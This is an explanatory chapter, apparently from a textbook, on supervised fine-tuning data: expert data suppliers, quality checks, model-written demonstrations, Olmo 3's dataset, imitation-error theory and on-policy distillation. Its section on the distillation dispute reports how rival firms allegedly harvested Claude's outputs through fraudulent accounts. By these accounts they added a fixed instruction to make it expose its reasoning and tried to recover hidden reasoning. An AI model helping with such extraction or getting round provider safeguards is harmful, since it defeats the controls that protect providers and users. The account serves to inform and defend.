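By 2025 the companies building the strongest models were paying for expertise that generalist contractors lack. One of the largest suppliers is Mercor, which began in 2023 as a recruiting service. Its competitors include Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models, and pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures come from 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, which relays a report by The Information. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, reported that Handshake's AI-training business has reached an annual revenue rate of nearly $1 billion. Demand is also spreading beyond American companies. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand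 for AI Training Data Grows* says that Mercor intends to open an Asian office in 2027 and hopes to sell to Chinese developers.

Pay varies widely. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* gives rates at Mercor of up to $45 an hour for a video editor, $150 for a poet and $250 for a dermatologist. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). These are advertised rates near the top of the market. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks suppliers' public listings, found in December 2026 that the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. Rates in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. Actual earnings can be far lower than advertised. According to Dagens PS's *Så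 mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, one company promised Swedish-speaking data labellers €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn reported pay as low as €3.

Expert answers also take much longer to write than InstructGPT's short responses. OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer questions like the one for biologists, and each answer took about two hours on average, a person involved told The Information. That comes to about $200 per answer before any supplier's fee. OpenAI used the answers to help its models with similar questions from customers, though it may not have trained on all of them as demonstrations.

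Companies also buy grading criteria (checklists for scoring a response) and test environments (simulated software where a model can practise a task). An investigation by the journalist Josh Dzieza for The Verge and New York Magazine, excerpted in Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, describes a Mercor project that combined demonstrations with criteria. Hundreds of people were writing prompts, then an ideal response to each, then a detailed checklist of what made it ideal. A longer Chinese version by 科技迷M (2026), *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, adds that each task took several hours and that AI companies have paid billions of dollars for such written standards because no objective test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement.

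None of these revenue figures separates demonstrations from criteria and environments, so the share that pays for demonstrations is unknown, though it is probably well under half. Hornstein and Weinberg say the lawyers and doctors grade models' answers, and Mint says Mercor's contractors review and critique what models produce. In July 2026 Mercor announced the purchase of Deeptune, a company that designs environments. The categories also overlap. Dagens PS describes experts who write problems hard enough to make a model fail and then correct its answer, and a developer could train on the corrected answer as a demonstration. A developer can also use criteria for SFT, to choose which responses to train on.

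### Working conditions

InstructGPT's contractors seem to have been fairly content. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 17 agreed that OpenAI paid them fairly. Later accounts are much less favourable. A contractor whom Bianet's *Humans in the machine* calls Victoria said the client on her project sharply cut the time allowed per task. Workers who ran over lost their pay for the task, and the workforce tripled, so they had to compete for tasks. Dzieza's investigation describes a project that its managers cancelled within days of a worker joining. In an exchange from the same investigation, quoted by almost-social (2026), workers asked how long a batch of tasks would last so they would know whether they could sleep, but nobody told them. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists low wages, unpaid training time and unclear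 evaluation metrics among the problems of American data workers.

Several disputes have reached the courts. By April 2026, Mercor faced three class actions over its use of independent contractors, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. Contractors had also accused it of dropping them and then offering them other work at a much lower rate. A data breach led to at least seven more class actions (PYMNTS, *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor said it strongly disputes the claims, and Meta paused its work with the company. In July 2026, a proposed class action accused another recruiter of AI trainers of wrongly treating thousands of people, including college students, as independent contractors, even though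 it decided what they worked on, how they did it and what they earned (Morse, *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*, 2026).

Poor working conditions can also affect the data. Workers who lose pay for running over time have a reason to skip the last check or paste in a chatbot's answer. A Mercor spokeswoman told reporters that the company had caught some contractors using AI to do their critiques, and that detecting this is one purpose of the time-tracking software it makes them install. It is unclear how much this lowers the quality of demonstrations.

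### Checking what people write

Developers can screen writers before hiring them, have two people answer the same prompt independently, ask a reviewer to read each response, or have an editor improve it. Screening is cheap because developers pay for it once per writer, while the other checks add a cost to every demonstration.

At $200 each, 13,000 demonstrations, about as many as InstructGPT used, would cost $2.6 million in writers' pay. Hiring a second writer for every prompt would double that to $5.2 million, while a half-hour review of each demonstration at the same hourly rate would add only $650,000. If a supplier passes on two thirds of what it charges, as Mercor does, the client pays 50% more than the workers receive. Even for OpenAI's much shorter tasks, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most of their comparisons to save money.

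Double writing is most useful for facts. Suppose each writer gets a fact right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1%. When they agree, the answer is right in at least 81 of 82 cases, or about 99%. They will disagree on 18 or 19% of the prompts, and someone has to settle those. The calculation fails if the mistakes aren't independent, for instance because both writers looked at the same faulty website or asked the same chatbot.

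When two worked solutions reach the same answer, that is weak evidence that the steps are correct, so a reviewer still has to read them. Two programmers will usually fix the same problem in different ways, and a developer learns more by running the tests on each fix than by comparing the two. Two writers can also give different advice without either being wrong.

Projects often divide writing, review and editing among different people. On Kozak's project, one team writes the prompts, another reviews the AI's answers, and a third fills in further information. Databricks employees adjusted examples that their colleagues had submitted. OpenAssistant volunteers could write several replies to one message, and others then ranked those replies. The organisers merged conflicting rankings with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that builds one order from majority preferences between pairs.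 Review, editing and ranking can remove errors, but they also pull the writing towards the taste of the reviewer, the editor or the majority.

### "Should I leave my job?"

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to quit their job and gives no other details. One competent writer might first ask about savings, health and other job offers. Another might set out the considerations on each side, and a third might advise looking for a new job before resigning. A few parts of a response have correct answers, such as the notice period that the law requires in a given country. A response would be bad if it got those wrong, or if it urged the user to resign without knowing anything about their situation. Many good responses would still recommend different things, and nobody could choose between them by consulting a reference work or running a test program.

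SFT doesn't resolve disagreements between writers. If several writers answer the same prompt, the model learns to copy their mix of answers, so the advice a user gets depends on chance. More often, a dataset has only one response per prompt. The model then learns from whichever writer happened to get the prompt, and the data doesn't record that others would have disagreed.

Several groups influenced what counted as a good response for InstructGPT. Contractors wrote the demonstrations. About three quarters of those who answered a survey were under 35, and more of them were Filipino or Bangladeshi than American. A different team might have given different advice about leaving a job, for example, because people's sense of the risk probably depends on their age and on what support their country gives the unemployed. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled the edge cases. Ouyang and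 colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told contractors to reward humility. Customers chose many of the topics, and the first people on the waiting list for access were OpenAI employees.

One experiment suggests that individual contractors' tastes mattered less than what the team had in common. The researchers divided the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the rankings of four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the preferences of those four groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the group left out with 69.6%. But all five groups had passed the same test and followed the same instructions, so the result is little evidence of how a team with a different background would have ranked the responses. The rankings also covered all kinds of responses, and people may disagree more about advice.

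A developer can reduce the role of chance by writing a policy, such as always asking about the user's circumstances first. This makes the demonstrations consistent and lets reviewers check them against the policy, but the model then copies the judgement of whoever wrote the policy. Averaging the writers' views isn't neutral either. Ouyang and colleagues point out that when a response mainly affects a minority group, it may be better to give more weight to contractors from that group. They also suggest training models that can represent the preferences of different groups, which would let an assistant answer a new graduate and a parent with a mortgage differently. The developer would still have to choose what the assistant tells someone who has given no details.

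## Demonstrations generated by models

If an expert's answer costs $200, two million demonstrations would cost $400 million. Developers who want that many therefore have models write the responses, and they do it in two ways.

A developer can sample responses from a teacher, usually a stronger model, and train the student to imitate them. In public debate, "distillation" usually means this, although the student gets only the teacher's text and not its probabilities. A developer can also use rejection sampling, in which the model being trained writes several responses to each prompt, and the developer selects the good ones with a check or a reward model and fine-tunes the model on them.

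A teacher's response can contain a fact or a method that the student lacks. When a model trains on its own responses, all the new information comes from the filter that selects among them. Without a filter the model would have nothing to learn, because the forward KL that SFT minimises is already zero when the model itself wrote the demonstrations in response to the same prompts. Developers often filter a teacher's responses too, so the use of a filter doesn't distinguish the two practices.

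Two early projects made model-written demonstrations popular. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues began with 175 tasks written by people, showed GPT-3 a few at a time, and had it write new instructions and then responses. They discarded instructions that closely resembled earlier ones and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the remaining 52,000 and their responses. Nobody filtered the responses for correctness, yet GPT-3 became much better at following instructions, probably because it had written the responses with worked examples in its prompt, and fine-tuning taught it to respond similarly without them. In March 2023, a group at Stanford adapted the procedure to make Alpaca. They used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500, then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them.

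### How Olmo 3's developers built their dataset

Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and its developers published both their SFT data and an account of how they made it, *Olmo 3* (2025). Their larger dataset, Dolci Think SFT, trains a model to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The version for the 7-billion-parameter model has 2,268,468 examples:

| Kind of prompt | Examples | Main teacher | Check on the response |
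|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 857,566 | QwQ-32B | 104,569 came from a verified set |
| Programming | 669,354 | QwQ-32B | tests, for at least 466,677 |
| Instructions with constraints | 358,915 | QwQ-32B | a program checks each constraint |
| Science | 99,269 | QwQ-32B | general filters only |
| Various languages | 98,597 | DeepSeek-R1 | general filters only |
| Conversation | 89,854 | DeepSeek-R1 | general filters only |
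| Safety | 89,642 | DeepSeek-R1 | general filters only |
| Tables, and questions about Olmo itself | 5,271 | DeepSeek-R1 | general filters only |

The developers took most of the prompts from other people's collections. Conversation prompts came from WildChat, a set of real chats with ChatGPT, and from OpenAssistant's volunteers. Most of the math problems came from OpenThoughts3, an open dataset that repeats each problem sixteen times with different responses, so its 752,997 examples may cover as few as 47,000 problems. For the constrained instructions, the developers reused prompts from their earlier Tülu 3 models and added requirements that a program can check.

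QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, had already written the OpenThoughts3 responses, some of which were cut off at a limit of 16,000 tokens. The developers had it rewrite those with twice the limit and dropped any that were still unfinished. For the largest set of programming problems, QwQ-32B wrote up to sixteen solutions to each problem, and the developers kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. About 41% of the examples in the whole dataset passed a check of the answer itself. That share doesn't include the OpenThoughts3 mathematics examples, which make up a third of the dataset.

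The developers then ran all the examples through general filters. These removed examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning or a lot of repetition, and examples that mentioned other AI developers, since a student model trained on them might give its teacher's name as its own. The filters also removed reasoning with many Chinese characters or with Chinese political values, both of which a Chinese teacher model can pass on. The developers cut requests for images and surplus greetings from WildChat, and judged from manual checks that this improved the model's behaviour. Before training the 32-billion-parameter model, they removed another 14,552 examples, some of which still gave the wrong identity.

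A model that has trained on a benchmark's questions will get a misleadingly high score. To prevent this, the developers split each question into overlapping runs of eight words or symbols and removed any training example that contained at least half of a question's runs. They made exceptions for stock phrases and for runs made up mostly of single mathematical symbols. This method catches copies but not paraphrases. The Everest question has ten words, so it contains three runs of eight, and changing "does" to "will" changes all three.

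To decide on the mixture, the developers trained one model on a base set of 100,000 OpenThoughts3 examples and others on the same set plus up to 100,000 examples from one more source. The average score across nine benchmarks was 39.2 with the base set alone and 47.3 with the addition of SYNTHETIC-2, the verified mathematics set. Adding instructions written around invented personas raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4 but lowered one programming score from 35.4 to 25.0. Every source raised at least one score, so the developers used some of each. That test is easy to pass, since a worthless source would probably raise one of nine scores by chance. When the developers replaced the base set's programming examples with some from Nvidia's Nemotron collection, eight of the nine scores fell, but the finished dataset still contains 113,777 Nemotron examples.

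The mixture as a whole seems to have worked. OpenThinker3, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on OpenThoughts3, scored 67.7 on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.6 after SFT. The Olmo model scored much higher on IFEval (77.9 against 51.7) and on safety tests (65.8 against 31.6). The two started from different base models, but the large gaps are in the areas where Olmo's developers had added data.

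A model that answers without a long chain of thought needs a different balance of training examples than a reasoning model does. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the dataset Olmo 3 built for training such a model. The dataset has about 2.1 million examples, including 227,579 demonstrations of tool use and 302,406 examples from WildChat, more than three times as many WildChat examples as the reasoning dataset has.

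### What a correctness filter keeps

Suppose a developer samples sixteen responses per problem from the model it is about to train and keeps the correct ones. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one correct response in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a problem it solves 10% of the time, that is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Here is what happens with 4,000 problems, 1,000 at each of four levels of difficulty:

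| Chance of solving the problem on one try | Problems solved at least once | Correct responses | Share of the resulting dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 14,400 | 60% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 8,000 | 33% |
| 10% | 815 | 1,600 | 7% |
| 1% | 149 | 160 | 0.7% |

The developer started with equal numbers of easy and hard problems and ended up with ninety times as many responses to the easiest as to the hardest. The model also has the least to learn from the responses to easy problems. The forward KL between the filtered responses and the model is −log p, where p is the model's solve rate, so it is 0.11 for a problem the model solves 90% of the time and 2.30 for one it solves 10% of the time.

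Keeping one correct response per problem helps a good deal, changing the shares to 34%, 34%, 27% and 5%. But 851 of the hardest problems are still missing, and the model would need about 168 tries at each to solve 81% of them. A developer can have the model try hard problems more often and easy ones less often, or use a teacher for problems the model never solves. The October survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes another option, in which the model sees the reference answer and reconstructs a solution. However, a model that already knows the answer may write a derivation that reaches it through faulty reasoning.

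Ordinary rejection sampling has a milder form of the same problem, because a check on the final answer also passes lucky guesses. If a model reasons soundly on 10% of its tries at a four-option multiple-choice question and guesses on the rest, it will pick the right option 32.5% of the time (10% + 90%/4), and 69% of the responses that pass will contain bad reasoning. If it reasons soundly on 90% of its tries, fewer than 3% will. So the filter is least reliable on hard problems, where good demonstrations are scarcest. Training on the passing responses could still raise the rate of sound reasoning from 10% to 31%, but most of the responses the model imitates would be guesses presented as reasoning.

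A model is less likely to guess the correct answer when that answer is a long number or a working program. However, the tests used to check programs may be wrong. A model-written test can reject a correct solution, which is then left out of the dataset, or miss a bug and let a faulty solution in.

### Choosing a teacher

Several studies in Yu and colleagues' survey found that a stronger teacher, though it solves more problems, doesn't always produce better demonstrations. Li and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher that reasons directly towards a conclusion can be more useful than one that explores many branches. Other researchers found that small models struggle to learn from long chains of thought. They had some success with shorter chains, with responses from smaller teachers, and with a medium-sized model that learns from the large teacher first and then teaches the small student.

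A plausible explanation is that the student must be able to follow the steps. A strong teacher might go from 331 hPa to 71 °C in a single line, while a weaker one writes out the formula for vapour pressure and substitutes the numbers. A small student can learn to do the substitution, but if it sees only the single line, it may learn to write a plausible temperature after a pressure without learning to calculate it.

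Familiar wording may also matter. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues found that chains of thought paraphrased by a language model could be better training data than ones constructed by people, even when the paraphrases contained errors. They take this as evidence that closeness to what the student would write can matter more than correctness. Some developers now select for closeness by collecting several teachers' responses to a prompt and keeping the one to which the student assigns the highest probability. If closeness were all that mattered, there would be no reason to use a teacher, because the student's own responses would be the closest.

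SFT on a good teacher's responses can also stop helping. Olmo 3 reports that further SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B, another strong reasoning model, made the Olmo model worse. The paper concludes that the model had learned nearly all it could from imitation. The same responses did help when used in preference pairs. The failure of further SFT probably had more to do with the two million examples the model had already trained on than with the teacher.

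Choosing which of a teacher's responses to keep by whether the final answer is correct is a weak method. Yu and colleagues report that Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) got better results by also selecting for steps that were relevant to the problem and followed from one another. Luo and colleagues (2025) found that cutting repetitive steps could improve performance, but that leaving in mistaken steps might help a model learn to check its work and backtrack. The possible benefit of mistaken steps fits with the paraphrasing result, though an error that the writer later corrects is different from one left uncorrected.

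These findings don't establish a rule for choosing a teacher. Changing the teacher usually changes the length, structure and difficulty of the responses at the same time, and Yu and colleagues warn that much of the evidence in this area is correlational. A developer choosing a teacher for a particular student would do better to train the student briefly on each candidate's responses and compare the results, much as Olmo 3's developers did with sources of prompts.

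### The dispute over rivals' models

The Stanford group released Alpaca for academic research only and acknowledged that OpenAI's terms of use forbade using the company's outputs to develop competing models. Three years later, the United States and China were in dispute over the same issue.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said this broke its terms of service and restrictions on access from China. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told a US House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

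By September, Anthropic was accusing seven companies. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Alibaba allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer by adding a fixed instruction to each request, then converted the transcripts into SFT data for its Qwen models. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its own users' conversations to Claude, which would have given it realistic prompts as well as strong responses. Moonshot allegedly passed customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi, and kept some of the exchanges for training.

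According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought logs of other people's conversations with Claude. Terms of use are a contract between a provider and its customers, and a company that buys logs from a third party may never have agreed to them. It is therefore less clear what the terms forbid in SenseTime's case than when a company runs fake accounts.

The US government sided with the US developers. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies and calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development. China's government rejected the allegations and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the allegations to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). In July, Moonshot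 denied that it had made its model Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

Large-scale extraction probably took place, since Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies all describe it and Anthropic gives specific dates, methods and account numbers. It is much less clear how much this extraction improved the Chinese models. A count of exchanges measures only how much text a company collected, and some exchanges served other purposes, such as grading answers or cleaning data. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Either the list contains mistakes or it covers later versions of DeepSeek's models.

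American developers have responded by closing suspicious accounts, sharing information about them and hiding their models' reasoning. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful as a demonstration. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) put the resulting fall in harvested data at around 90 to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company reported a false positive rate below 0.1%. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The agencies also recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers, which would harm any legitimate customer a provider misidentified.

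Hiding the reasoning may protect less than these figures suggest, because a rival that can collect only final answers and summaries still gets useful demonstrations. OpenAI trained copies of one student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity, giving some the exact reasoning and others only the summaries that users see. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after SFT, the students given the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, they did better only at the largest amount of computing power tested, and the students given summaries did better at smaller amounts.

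Hardly anyone in the dispute objects to distillation itself. Anthropic and the agencies call it legitimate, and Anthropic notes that laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. In Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook*, Lambert objects to people describing the technique in nefarious terms when it covers many standard practices. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 shows how much open research depends on it. DeepSeek had released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, so the institute had the permission that Anthropic says its rivals lacked.

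Those who defend training on a rival's outputs without permission mostly accuse the rival of double standards. Computer Weekly and Tom's Hardware both point out that the American companies face accusations of training on other people's work without permission. The charge is fair, but it doesn't justify fake accounts or selling customers one model under another's name. A better argument is that distillation spreads expensive capabilities cheaply, particularly when the resulting model's weights are free to download. However, it also gives developers less reason to pay for research that their competitors can copy.

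Anthropic and OpenAI also argue that distillation spreads dangerous capabilities without the safeguards. Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. However, the student model's developer can choose to pass on some safeguards. Olmo 3's developers had DeepSeek-R1 write nearly 90,000 responses to safety prompts, and a company distilling Claude could include Claude's refusals in the training data. Distillation couldn't copy the classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside Claude, because they are separate software.

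## Why small imitation errors build up

Teacher forcing doesn't train a model to continue from its own mistakes. Researchers who trained robots and game-playing programs by example ran into this problem years before chat assistants existed, and they worked out how fast the mistakes can add up.

In behaviour cloning, a learner trains on recordings of an expert performing a task and learns to predict the expert's action in each state. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the prompt plus everything written so far as the state and the next token as the action, which makes SFT a case of behaviour cloning. In reinforcement learning, the learner needs no expert because it chooses its own actions and gets a reward for the results, but it can only learn from good actions that it happens to try. A cloning learner sees good actions from the start but never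 finds out what its own actions would have led to.

### The argument for quadratic growth

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of a clone's mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. The argument has three premises:

1. In states that the expert visits, the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε per step.
2. A wrong action can lead to a state that no demonstration covers.
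3. The clone does worse in such states, and may never get back to familiar ones.

Suppose a bad step adds a penalty of at most 1. The clone makes a mistake with average probability ε at each of T steps, and each mistake can spoil at most T steps. The expected extra penalty is therefore at most T × ε × T, or T²ε. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the bound would be Tε. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 1 if mistakes don't spread and 100 if they do, which is the maximum for the whole task.

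The bound is a ceiling, and the actual cost depends on what happens after a mistake. Here is the expected number of bad steps for ε = 0.01 under different assumptions:

| After a mistake | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next step is back to normal | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| The clone has a 20% chance of recovering at each step | 0.3 | 4.6 | 47 |
| Every step is bad until another mistake cancels the first | 0.5 | 29 | 476 |
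| Every later step is bad | 0.5 | 37 | 901 |
| Upper bound, T²ε | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

The row with cancelling mistakes uses a formula that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote from earlier work on predicting sequences. Even a modest chance of recovery keeps the total error roughly proportional to the sequence length, so most of the disagreement about language models is over whether they recover from mistakes.

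Ross and Bagnell's later paper with Gordon describes clones that recovered badly from mistakes in two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a learner that copied a person's steering kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it trained on, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a clone that ended up right against one often stayed stuck there.

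### Do language models recover?

For text, ε should be much lower than the rate at which a model's tokens differ from the demonstration's, because differences such as writing "Roughly" where the demonstrator wrote "About" are harmless. But responses can be very long, and a model that makes one harmful mistake per 10,000 tokens would still make about three in a 32,000-token chain of thought.

Language models are also less likely than a racing clone to reach a state unlike anything in their training data. Their pretraining text contains many wrong statements followed by corrections, so a model that has just written that water boils at 100 °C on Everest has some basis for correcting the error. Training on a reasoning model's chains of thought adds more examples, since these often include recognition of an earlier mistake.

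Experiments on whether models recover from their own errors give mixed results. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that language models of the time lost some quality when they continued their own text, but that the loss was limited and didn't increase with the length of that text. One wrong number would hardly affect the paper's measures of general quality, diversity and consistency.

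*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on a task in which they look up numbers in a dictionary and keep a running total over many turns. According to a summary of the results in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters became less accurate per step over time, and mistakes in a model's history caused further mistakes whatever the model's size. Asking models to check their own work didn't fully fix this. Showing a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model only its most recent turns helped a good deal, but that works only when a task doesn't depend on earlier turns.

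Letting the Qwen3 models reason before each answer removed the effect of past mistakes. So whether mistakes lead to more mistakes depends on how a language model is trained and used. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* found that when a model wrote out a counter and increased it by one at each step, the counter stayed accurate where the running total had failed. It also cites work showing that models that go wrong in a conversation do not recover.

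### When length stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning can escape the growth with length altogether. Take an expert who always does the same thing in the same state. With n demonstrations, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the clone falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward that a whole response can earn, and |Π| is the number of different ways of behaving that the clone could learn. The length T doesn't appear. The result depends on four conditions:

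- Training minimises the log loss, as SFT does.
- The clone's network is able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly.
- The same parameters choose the action at every step, as in a language model, so that |Π| need not grow with the length.
- The total reward has a fixed cap, for example one mark for a correct final answer. If every step earns its own mark, R grows with the length and the shortfall grows in proportion to it, but not with its square.

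This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who take ε as given, while Foster and colleagues consider how small training makes it. The clone and the expert pass through the same states until the clone first departs from the expert, so the shortfall is at most R times the chance of a departure anywhere in the response. A longer demonstration also gives the clone more steps to learn from. With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, the chance of a departure is 63%. If the clone learns from responses ten times as long and the extra steps reduce ε to 0.001, the chance is still 63%.

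Foster and colleagues trained models to imitate experts at controlling a simulated walking robot and playing an Atari game, on tasks of 50 to 500 steps. The models did not fall significantly further short of the experts on longer tasks. The gap did grow with length when a small GPT-2-style model had to close a string of brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this to the task getting harder, because the expert's network needed to be more complex to close longer strings.

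SFT meets the conditions on the loss and the parameters, but often not the others. Human demonstrators vary, and for a varied expert the error bound shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n for n demonstrations. If every step also earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length. A student too small to copy its teacher exactly has a minimum error per step that more data cannot remove. Foster and colleagues show that, for a simpler loss that just counts mismatches, this minimum error brings back the growth with length. For the log loss, their guarantee holds only if the student can get close to the teacher over whole responses, which is much stricter than getting close at each token.

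They also construct a case, which they admit is somewhat contrived, where an expert's opening move is too complicated to imitate but a bad opening is easy to correct. A learner that can ask the expert what to do next masters this task quickly, while one that only copies demonstrations needs a great many of them. A small student model learning from a large teacher may be in a similar position.

### On-policy data and DAgger

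On-policy data are responses sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy data come from any other source, including people, teacher models and earlier versions of the model. Zhao and colleagues separate this distinction from the one between online and offline training, which depends on whether new data keep arriving or the dataset is fixed.

A model's own responses become off-policy as soon as the model changes. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from October 2025, describes fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered responses. On average, training on such data should not change the model, yet its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. A possible explanation is that each batch differs slightly from the model's probabilities by chance, so the first update moves the model a little and the remaining responses then come from an older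 version.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is a way of getting an expert's help with the states that the learner actually reaches. It works as follows:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner perform the task and record the states it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action that the expert would take there.
4. Add the labelled states to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

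If a kart drifts towards the edge of the track, the expert now supplies the steering to bring it back. Ross and colleagues found that after 15 rounds their kart never fell off the track. They also proved that, given enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant. Here ε is now the error rate on the states that the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can undo a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length T. When the expert cannot recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T.

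DAgger suits steering better than writing, because for writing a person would have to read thousands of unfinished and often faulty drafts and supply the next token for each. A teacher model can provide equivalent labels for every position in a response at once.

### On-policy distillation, step by step

Thinking Machines cite DAgger as an inspiration for their version of on-policy distillation, which repeats these steps:

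1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response in a single pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each of the student's tokens.
3. For each token, the program subtracts the log of the teacher's probability from the log of the student's.
4. The program uses the negative of this difference as that token's reward and updates the student with standard reinforcement learning software.

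Averaged over the student's responses, the quantity that training reduces is

L = Σₜ [log p_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

This is the reverse KL. Suppose the student answers the Everest question with "Water boils there at about 100 °C". With invented probabilities, the last three tokens might get these scores:

| Student's token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Difference of logs | Effect on the token |
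|---|---|---|---|---|
| about | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.22 | slightly more likely |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 3.40 | much less likely |
| °C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | none |

The teacher's probabilities penalise the token where the student's answer went wrong. An automatic check would give the whole response one failing score, and it would take many responses to identify which token caused the failure. In a real example from Thinking Machines, a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and doesn't account for the ice melting. The penalty falls on the phrases that led to the mistake but not on the wrong final answer, which is predictable by that point.

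The update ignores how a token affects later ones. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that this makes the gradient a biased estimate of the gradient of the reverse KL over whole responses, but a much steadier one. The upper bound on its variance grows with the square of the response length instead of the fourth power.

### What Thinking Machines found

Thinking Machines first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on responses to 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts-3, which brought its score on the 2024 AIME to 60%. They then estimated how much computation, in floating-point operations, it would take to reach 70% in different ways:

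| Further training | AIME 2024 | Teacher's computation | Student's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More SFT, to 2 million prompts | about 70% (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation, 150 steps | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

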